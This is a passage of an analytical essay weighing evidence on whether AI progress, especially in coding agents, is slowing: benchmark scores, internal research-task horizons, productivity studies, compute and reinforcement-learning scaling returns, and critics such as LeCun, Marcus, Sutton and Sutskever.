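All eight models score within 11 points of one another on version 1.1, but they are spread over 28 points on version 2.0. From the first version to the second, Opus 5.5 loses only 9 points, while Kimi K3 loses more than 26. The stricter version shows large differences in how well models handle demanding work, though the older scores alone could have suggested that the industry was converging on a common limit. Cognition tested every model at its best effort setting, so a poor choice of setting doesn't explain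 the spread.

These scores compare competitors, so they don't show how fast any one company's models are improving. For Anthropic, a rough comparison is possible between Opus 4.8 in June and Opus 5.5 in October. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 tasks and 51.8 per cent on all 150. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 per cent, but it is unclear which set of tasks this covers. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports the score on the hardest 100. If the 54.6 per cent is also for those tasks, Opus 5.5's odds of success are 2.3 times those of Opus 4.8. If it is for all 150, they are only 1.1 times as high. The revision from version 1.0 to 1.1 may also have changed the scores. The evidence is compatible with either a large gain in acceptable code within a few months or hardly any.

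Cognition sells a coding agent and supplies all the results, so outside confirmation would be valuable. It keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but makes it hard for others to check the grading. The models run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The sharpest contrast between benchmarks and actual work comes from AI companies' own records. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, has used these records to argue against forecasts that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times as strong as it is just to sustain itself. He extended the case with newer data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that November.

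His main source is OpenAI, which in September published its AI systems' monthly success rates from January to July on real research tasks of different lengths. Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, covering a single period. In November, OpenAI published a longer series that used a revised method.

Naam calculates from these figures that the models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. OpenAI's own figure is lower, but Naam raised it to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the AI used.

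Benchmarks imply far longer tasks. From the newest models' scores on Epoch's index, Naam estimates 80 per cent horizons of nearly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and about six hours at Google, 41 times the real figure. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, had predicted tasks lasting months by this time. Naam puts its overestimate at more than a hundredfold, although the project has since revised its forecasts.

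Part of the gap comes from how each side measures time. An expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers whose times METR uses, so an expert might finish a nine-hour METR task in under an hour. Naam mentions this and replies that the gaps he finds are much larger than tenfold. But if the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gaps would be only about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. Benchmark horizons grow that much in seven or eight months if they double every four months.

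The 80 per cent standard also makes real-world horizons very sensitive to impossible requests. If a tenth of all requests are impossible, a model must succeed on 89 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. On the curve that METR's figures imply for GPT-5, this would cut the 80 per cent horizon by more than half. If 15 per cent of requests were impossible, the horizon would fall by more than four fifths, and above 20 per cent the model could not reach the standard on tasks of any length. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite, but a company's daily work includes them. Naam's adjustment deals with this problem for OpenAI, and he finds that its uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions.

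How fast the real-world horizon grows matters more to the plateau question than how long it is. If it doubled every four months, as the benchmark horizon does, a 33-fold gap would mean only that real work lagged benchmarks by about 20 months. But Naam says the gap is widening. At 80 per cent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicted.

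This is direct evidence that benchmark gains don't carry over fully to work, but it comes from one company and a short period. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show growth. The benchmark trend predicts about one doubling over the four months from June to October, and a change in the kind of work researchers handed over could hide that. As researchers come to trust a model, they may give it vaguer or more difficult tasks of the same length. The measured horizon could then stay flat while the model improved. The horizon could also rise without the model improving, if researchers learned which requests fail and stopped making them.

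The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's September essay on his blog, described himself as agnostic. He thought that the argument rested on many assumptions and that only time would settle it. Smith also noted that AI is improving rapidly even without a runaway loop, and Naam agrees. Naam expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and he allows that he may be underestimating it, as forecasters often have. His evidence is a reason to doubt forecasts built on benchmark trends, but it does not show that models have stopped improving.

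### Productivity in projects and companies

METR's maintainer study and FrontierCode test different models on the same tasks, so their results mostly reflect the model and its harness. The results of productivity studies also depend on the people who use the model and how their employers organise the work.

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. That time includes writing requests, waiting for the agent, and reading and correcting its code, so the trial measured how well developers and tools worked together. The best models at the time passed the tests on 40 to 52 per cent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR says its maintainer study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, because many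 patches that pass the tests still need more work.

In a February 2026 update, METR said AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier. But it could not measure the change reliably, because some developers did not want to work without AI and either stayed out of the study or did not submit some of their tasks. Developers who expect the largest benefit from AI are the most likely to refuse to work without it, so their absence probably makes AI look less helpful than it is.

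Counts of finished work are an even less direct measure of the model's ability. He et al. found that pull requests had risen to 2.09 times their baseline. But a team can also open more pull requests by splitting its work into smaller pieces, and someone still has to review each one. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent.

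Both of their figures could be true of a very capable model. Suppose that writing code takes 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and that deciding what to build, reviewing and testing take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the team can produce about 1.3 times as many releases. Even if the coding took no time at all, the team could produce only 1.56 times as many. In such a company, output would level off however much the next model improved, until the company also sped up the other 64 per cent of the work.

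## What the gains cost in computing power

Higher scores alone do not show that more computing power still improves models, because better methods, data or harnesses can also raise scores. A clean test would compare models that differ only in computing power, but the leading companies rarely publish such comparisons. Outsiders have to rely on a series of loss figures from OpenAI, training curves for two of its reasoning models, and the token counts and prices of finished models.

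### OpenAI's loss figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity, or average loss per token, of its models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

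| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model behind OpenAI's recent mathematics results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50 to 51% |

The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 applies to every token, so its effect compounds. For a 100-token passage of code written by programmers, the newer model assigns about 3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

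The test text is OpenAI's internal code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes that quotes OpenAI staff on that model, says this code was chosen because it has never been public, so a model can't lower its loss by memorising it. But a company could lower this loss by adding more code to its training data, without improving the model in general.

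The loss has not fallen steadily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the plot as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and a steep improvement from GPT-5.3 on. If that is right, the people who said in late 2024 that pretraining had stalled were largely right about OpenAI at the time. Coding scores still rose greatly in those years, so the gains must have come mostly from reinforcement learning and inference. In 2026 pretraining began to improve again.

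The flat stretch may be misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, after GPT-4, and the plot may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, the total loss is spread over fewer tokens, and a model that had improved from 0.91 to 0.82 would still show about 0.91. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used little test text.

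Even a perfect loss series would not be enough to calculate the return on computing power, because OpenAI published no compute figures and does not know the irreducible loss of its code. The table below uses the earlier scaling law, with its exponent of 0.05, to estimate how much more computing power the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have required if methods had stayed the same.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss, before and after | Computing power required |
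|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 to 0.76 | 37 times |
| 0.3 | 0.61 to 0.46 | 280 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.26 | 9,000 times |

None of these is an estimate of how much computing power OpenAI used, since better methods produced part of the gains. Pachocki credits the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, but he doesn't say how much research and computing power each contributed. His figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pretrained models are getting better again, but they provide no evidence about whether each doubling of computing power improves the models more or less than it used to.

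### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, comes closest to a test of size alone. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that many people found it disappointing and took it as support for the previous autumn's headlines that scaling was dead. However, Mowshowitz finds that on OpenAI's plot, GPT-4.5 scores about as well as GPT-5.5, released 14 months later. The larger pretraining run lowered the loss, as the scaling law predicts, but users were disappointed because they had expected a lower loss to improve the model's abilities more noticeably.

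Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was probably the first numbered GPT model with a smaller final training run than its predecessor. The exact numbers are uncertain, but Epoch illustrates its reasoning with round figures. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in later training, the reinforcement learning methods that appeared around September 2024 could match its performance with the same $2 million of later training and only $20 million of pretraining.

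Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a bigger model needs more experiments, each slower and more expensive, and OpenAI had to respond to Anthropic's lead in coding. OpenAI's projected research spending on computing still grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so it did not cut its overall use of computing power.

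We therefore can't conclude from GPT-5 that pretraining had stopped working. OpenAI had found something that took less compute to scale. A small gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would also be weak evidence about returns to training compute, because GPT-5 used less of it.

### How much reinforcement learning a gain requires

The best public evidence on returns to RL comes from two charts that OpenAI released with its reasoning model o1 in 2024. They show how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with the computing power used for RL and for inference. Ord compared the slopes of the two charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Increasing inference compute about 100-fold raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent.

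Each tenfold increase in inference compute quadrupled the model's odds of solving a problem, and each tenfold increase in RL compute doubled them. Raising the success rate from 20 to 80 per cent multiplies the odds by 16, so it takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute. A later OpenAI chart shows a similar trend for RL. From early o1 to the finished o3, RL compute increased 10,000-fold and the score rose from 26 to 88 per cent, slightly more than a doubling of the odds per tenfold increase.

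The return is probably poor mainly because a model learns so little from each attempt. In pretraining, a model learns a little from every token of text, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and receive only one piece of feedback, such as whether the tests passed. Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining per unit of computing power.

Even so, gains from RL took little computing power at first because companies had been using so little for it. The table below counts pretraining compute as 1 unit and assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain.

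| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute raises the total training cost by 9 per cent, while the fourth multiplies it by nine. A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the point where RL uses as much compute as pretraining. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, with room for one or two more cheap tenfold increases. He calculated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times the RL compute, which no company could afford once RL makes up most of the training cost.

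The LessWrong forecast that growth in task length would slow in 2026 or 2027 relies on the same arithmetic. Epoch AI also expected the pace to end, citing an estimate that companies could increase RL training tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL would go from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to 100 per cent in eight months. Epoch's public index showed no clear slowdown by September 2026, but this doesn't refute Ord, because OpenAI's pretraining had started to improve again in the meantime and may have made up for fading gains from RL.

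Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's reasoning but treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the original chart's axis, there were few data points, and the slope depends on the training method. In one experiment, at much smaller scale, performance improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in computing power with a newer RL method as with an older one. If OpenAI's methods had improved by the same factor, the 10,000-fold requirement would shrink to 100-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL when it was 1 per cent of the cost. Ord's direct measurements stop at o3, so nobody outside the companies knows how well RL scales with the methods of late 2026.

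### The cost of running a model on a task

Much of the gain from RL appears only when the model is also allowed to write more. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the non-reasoning model that Anthropic probably built it from. At equal length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, and a company must pay for those extra tokens on every task. Ord fears that scaling will increasingly mean giving a model more time instead of making it more intelligent.

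In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that a higher cost may only reflect a larger task. If an agent costs ten times as much on a ten-hour task as on a one-hour task, its cost relative to a human worker hasn't changed. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where models probably gained by using much more compute on the same problem. In a second analysis, Redwood Research compares token costs with human wages on METR's tasks and argues that Ord's method overestimates what agents cost per hour.

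METR's curves of cost against task length can't settle the dispute. Greenblatt pointed out in a forum discussion of his post that they show what an agent had achieved when it was cut off early, and that an agent that knew its budget from the start might do better with the same money.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling. To score about 27 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch very roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Epoch warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained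 to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than on other work.

Falling prices don't necessarily make the best results cheaper. If the price of a given level of performance falls to a fifth in a year, but a developer uses ten times the resources to set a new record, the record run costs twice as much as last year's.

Recent results from OpenAI suggest that companies can sometimes improve their models without spending more per task. In simulated runs of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. Time is only a rough guide to computing power, because faster hardware also shortens a run, but OpenAI also says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost.

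In other cases, a lead does depend on spending. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* notes that Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, it ties with its rivals at 62 points. Most of OpenAI's own graphs from November also show Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models reaching similar top scores, but OpenAI's models reach them at a much lower cost. OpenAI chose which graphs to publish, so the price difference may be smaller on other tests.

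### Many agents on one problem

A company can also spend more on inference by running many agents at once. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from around 10,000 agents over 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work for a single agent. In an October 2026 essay, Naam argues that we can learn little from such numbers about how much each additional agent contributed.

Naam distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. Under a power law, output grows as the input raised to a fixed exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are worse, because each tenfold increase in input adds only the same amount. Returns can be worse still, with each tenfold increase adding less than the one before. Naam places the gains on hard problems from extra agents in the last two groups. He agrees that more agents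 finish many problems sooner, but doubts that they can solve much harder ones.

One of his figures comes from OpenAI's research staff, who used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the extra tokens alone had caused the increase in experiments, the exponent would be about 0.1. But experiments also need computing power, so a shortage of processors could have limited how many were run, however good the agents were.

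Extra attempts at coding tasks help less than one might hope, partly because copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. In the randomness study by Bjarnason and colleagues, an open model solved 34.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt and 52.9 per cent with five. If each task had had the same 34.4 per cent chance of being solved on every attempt, five attempts would have solved 88 per cent. More copies can't help with a task that the model never solves. Agents that share their findings can do better, because one can build on another's partial result.

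Naam concedes that there are fewer experiments with large teams of agents than he would like and that the returns may change. His argument also concerns only the number of agents. Noah Smith, who published it, wasn't sure how much the argument mattered while the underlying models were still improving steadily.

### How fast methods improve

Better methods let a developer get the same result with less computing power. This gain multiplies with any increase in computing power, so a developer with five times the computing power and methods three times as efficient can train a model that would have needed 15 times the computing power with the old methods.

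Estimates of the yearly improvement are about 3-fold, 6-fold and 16- to 60-fold, and they differ mainly because they measure different things. The lowest describes how much less training compute a model needs to reach the same pretraining loss, so it leaves out gains made after pretraining. Measures based on scores from many benchmarks also include gains from reinforcement learning, so they are higher. The highest estimates come from tracking which model reaches a given score with the least compute each year.

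That last method counts several things as efficiency gains that aren't better training. Developers can train a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model's training compute then leaves out the compute used to train the large one. If the large model took 100 units and the small one takes 5 to match it, efficiency seems to have improved 20-fold, though nobody could have trained the small model first. Newer models may also have been trained on more of the benchmark's answers, or may write longer chains of thought, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference.

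Individual improvements can be large even without these effects. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, credits Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch), with a twofold saving in computing power. It also compares three families of models, the oldest from 2021, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a short passage. The saving was more than tenfold, without imitation of larger models or machine-written training text. Both are single examples, and savings on one test may not carry over to coding.

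For a company that wants to reach the frontier, the threefold figure is probably the safest one to use for pretraining. The higher figures are more useful for estimating how soon competitors can match an existing model with less computing power.

### If spending stopped growing

Like the hypothetical laboratory in the first section, a company can keep up its yearly progress despite diminishing returns as long as its effective computing power (computing power times efficiency) keeps multiplying.

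The table below shows a scenario in which spending on computing power levels off but methods keep improving. It rests on three assumptions: training compute now grows fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for the largest training runs; task length doubles every four months; and the logarithm of task length rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective computing power.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective computing power, before and after | Doubling time of task length afterwards |
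|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold to 3-fold | 10 months |
| 6-fold | 30-fold to 6-fold | 8 months |
| 16-fold | 80-fold to 16-fold | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 300-fold to 60-fold | 6 months |

Under the threefold estimate, progress would be about 40 per cent as fast as before, but task length would still more than double every year.

The slowdown could be milder, because the best models have not followed the trend of fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, or at most 1.6-fold growth a year. If growth had stayed at that rate, stopping it would lengthen the doubling time only from four months to less than six, even with threefold yearly gains in efficiency.

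But better methods also depend on spending, because researchers find them by running experiments. OpenAI's research budget for computing is many times the cost of one final training run. If a company stopped adding computing power, its efficiency gains would probably slow too, because it would have to find each further improvement with the same number of processors. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord expects the boost from scaling to halve. Ben West, a commenter there, asked why it would halve only once instead of shrinking with each generation of models. If RL has become as expensive as Ord calculates, a gradual decline seems the more natural prediction.

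Automated research could offset some of this demand for computing power. OpenAI's Pachocki thinks AI systems could quickly find many improvements to pretraining as early as 2027, much as they recently found solutions to open problems in mathematics. He says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's latest models, but he attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to other causes.

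## The argument that language models are a dead end

Critics of language models often claim both that the gains from scaling are already shrinking and that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, however well they score. Neither claim implies the other. An agent could solve every task on a coding benchmark and still be unable to learn a new job over six months. Progress could also stall for years and then resume with a later language model.

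Ilya Sutskever's views show how easily people confuse the claim that scaling is reaching a plateau with the claim that language models are a dead end. In late 2024 he said that the gains from bigger pretraining runs had levelled off, and sceptics have quoted him ever since. But in November 2025, after an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he wrote that scaling current methods would keep producing improvements, though something important would still be missing. He therefore rejects the first claim for current methods as a whole but accepts a version of the second.

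Rising coding scores are direct evidence against the first claim, but they are evidence against the second only when a critic has named something that language models supposedly can't do and that a coding task requires.

### What four critics think is missing

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He has called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI. One of his arguments is that text contains too little information about the physical world. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and its eyes have sent its brain roughly 10^15 bytes in that time. A large language model learns from about 10^13 tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which is 50 times less. LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching video, and to develop a world model, meaning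 the ability to predict what will happen if they act. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, so comparing bytes overstates the difference, but LeCun replies that a learner needs this repetition to discover regularities.

LeCun's other argument, from 2023, is that errors compound with each token. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of 1,000 tokens succeeds 37 per cent of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. He said that only a major redesign could fix this.

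Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks are reliable only on inputs similar to their training examples. In an experiment from the 1990s, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it failed to copy the final 1, though a person would have seen the rule at once. Marcus believes that much larger language models have the same weakness, and he wants to combine networks with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to any input.

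Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, is also a critic, even though supporters of scaling often quote his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. The essay argues that general methods that exploit more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. In September 2025, Sutton told Patel that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He argued that they have no goal in the world, so nothing that happens there can correct them. He also said that they stop learning when training ends, whereas animals learn all their lives.

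Patel (2025) had made a practical version of this argument three months earlier. He thinks large companies make little use of language models because the models don't improve on the job, which makes it hard to get ordinary human-like work out of them. He rejects the explanation that managers are too conservative. He compares the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing notes for the next student, who has never held the instrument either.

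Sutskever's argument is the most relevant to coding. He divides recent history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research with much bigger computers. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, because they generalise far worse than people. He gives the example of a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one and, when the user points that out, brings back the first. He compares such a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and thinks a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. Sutskever suspects that companies choose RL tasks with the benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models score better on benchmarks than their usefulness would suggest.

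These critics disagree about what to build instead. Marcus wants more built-in structure, an approach *The Bitter Lesson* warns against. Sutton puts reinforcement learning at the centre, while LeCun wants to use as little of it as possible because trial and error takes so many attempts. LeCun and Marcus have argued about symbols for years. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, so he is more optimistic than many people who cite him. Their agreement that something is missing therefore supports any one critic's position less than a list of names would suggest.

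### November 2024 and the Orion reports

The view that scaling had reached a plateau spread in November 2024. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees thought it was not reliably better at coding. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes, partly because it did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training. It also reported that Google and Anthropic were having trouble with their next models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that there was no wall.

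The reports seem to have been right about Orion, which became GPT-4.5. OpenAI's loss figures also suggest that its pretraining was making little progress at the time.

But overall progress did not slow over the next year, although many readers had concluded that it would. The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49 per cent in October 2024 to 80.9 per cent in November 2025, a 4.4-fold increase in the odds of success. METR's time horizon for the best models rose about eightfold, from roughly 40 minutes for o1 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The sceptics were right that pretraining had a problem, but RL and inference made up for it.

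### August 2025 and the reception of GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed people for a different reason. OpenAI had encouraged very high expectations, and people expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They got a modest improvement on o3, which was four months old. A smaller problem was that the launch went badly. One chart of SWE-bench Verified scores had a taller bar for 52.8 per cent than for 69.1 per cent.

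Much of the disagreement about GPT-5 depends on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, against 69.1 per cent for o3. Its odds of success were 1.3 times those of o3 and six times those of GPT-4o a year earlier. Most free ChatGPT users had never tried o3, and GPT-5 was the first reasoning model many of them had used. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called the release a small step for intelligence but "a giant leap for normal people". He thought that o1 and o3 had already delivered the shock people were waiting for, and that other recent releases had been incremental.

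In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research recalled that there had been good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. If those arguments had been right, models might have completed eight-hour tasks half the time by the time he wrote. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 at that success rate was 2 hours 17 minutes.

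In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but not much faster. Companies had scaled up reinforcement learning enormously and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but he found no very large jumps. The length of tasks that models could complete had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. He noted that the data also fitted a single jump at o3, followed by progress at closer to the old rate. He had expected somewhat more improvement on agentic software engineering, and now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, was substantially less likely to arrive before 2029.

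Some people drew this conclusion from GPT-5 alone. A commenter on Greenblatt's post wrote that many people had lengthened their timelines because OpenAI delivered an iterative update. Greenblatt told another reader that his own change of view was mostly not about GPT-5, and that its release had only prompted him to write up the year. His approach is sounder because one launch is weak evidence of a trend.

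He guessed that progress would feel fairly steady over the next year, and METR's later results roughly agree. Starting from GPT-5's revised figure of 214 minutes, one doubling every 135 days would lead to 12-hour tasks by the end of March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early February, about two months earlier, which is a small difference for such an uncertain estimate. Under the argument for very fast progress, models would have reached eight hours in mid-2025, about half a year before they did. The prediction that progress would stall after GPT-5 was much further off.

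### The Stanford AI100 report

The idea of a plateau returned to the news on 10 November 2026, when Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its third report. The study asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker.

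The panel's wording is milder than that headline. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Lucy Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 main findings. In the first, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but says that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which shifts the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. In the last, it calls the pace of development unprecedented and expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if that pace continues.

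Constantin explains the first finding by saying that new, high-quality data is running short and that the computing power for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

A shortage of text would make further pretraining less effective, but it wouldn't show that returns are already falling. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of it. The shortage matters less for coding than for most fields, because agents can produce new attempts at programming tasks and developers can use tests to grade them. Many developers now use "scaling" to include reinforcement learning and inference. By that definition, a shift towards reasoning only changes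 where companies add computing power.

Hooker had argued for smaller models in an essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), an AI-written article with unreliable details, repeats the best-known example. Llama 3 8B outscored Falcon 180B, which has about 22 times as many parameters, only a year after Falcon's release. But the computing power used in training also depends on the amount of data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the usual formula Falcon took only about five times as much computing power. That is still a large gain in efficiency, but it doesn't show that adding computing power has stopped helping.

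The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its effects do not appear in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. This is evidence about the investment, since a model can improve quickly without repaying what it cost. The report's evidence on jobs is mixed. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) says the panel cites a Stanford estimate that, by June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations such as programming and customer service was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. An Anthropic study found slower hiring of young people but no extra unemployment, and Danish data showed no effect on earnings or hours.

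The *AI Index*, another large report from the Stanford institute behind AI100, concluded earlier in 2026 that AI capability "is accelerating, not plateauing", as quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The two reports are compatible, because the *Index* describes scores and AI100 describes the supply of data and computing power. The *Index* is also imperfect evidence, because it reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in a year, although the best score developers had published by the end of 2025 was 80.9 per cent.

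### What coding agents have refuted

Coding results are most damaging to LeCun's argument about errors. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens on a long task and succeeds half the time. By his reasoning, each token would have to carry a 0.0007 per cent chance of a fatal error. Either models have become that accurate or, more likely, they recover from mistakes, and LeCun's conclusion fails in both cases.

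LeCun identified a real weakness. Sinha and colleagues found it in models that answered without reasoning, but not in models trained with RL to reason. Developers had fixed it by changing the training, without the redesign LeCun thought necessary, unless he would count RL as that redesign.

This raises the question of what counts as a language model. In 2020 the term meant a network trained to predict text, but by 2026 people also used it for agents trained with RL that use tools through a harness. Marcus argued in 2025 that models that call a code interpreter support his case, because an interpreter is a symbolic system that follows explicit rules. Sutton could also claim some support for his view, because RL on coding tasks teaches a model from the results of its own actions.

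The critics have a point, since nobody has shown that pretraining alone could produce today's agents. But if RL and tools count as departures from language models, the claim that language models are a dead end doesn't apply to the systems companies are building. It could be true even if those systems improved until they matched people at everything. A critic who wants to predict the future of current AI has to say which additions would still leave it short of human ability.

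Sutton's complaint about learning holds up better than the others under this changed definition. RL ends before release, and a model's parameters normally stay the same while customers use it. An agent can read notes from earlier sessions, and a company can train its next model on records of how people used the last one, but neither is much like the way an employee gets to know a project over months. This matters because an agent starts as a newcomer every time, and people who know a project work much faster than newcomers. Coding benchmarks barely test this kind of learning, because each task starts afresh.

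The low scores on Real-SWE's private code give some support to Marcus's claim about unfamiliar material, although people also do worse on code they have never seen. But GPT-6 Astra roughly doubled its predecessor's odds of success on Alibaba's test, which was new to both. Models can therefore be less reliable on new material and still be improving on it.

### Whether progress in coding carries over to other work

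Even if agents keep getting better at programming, they may not get better at other work, because most of it has no automatic tests for RL to use. A business strategy may take two years to produce a result, and even then nobody can tell how much of it was luck. Naam points out that benchmarks miss such work for the same reason.

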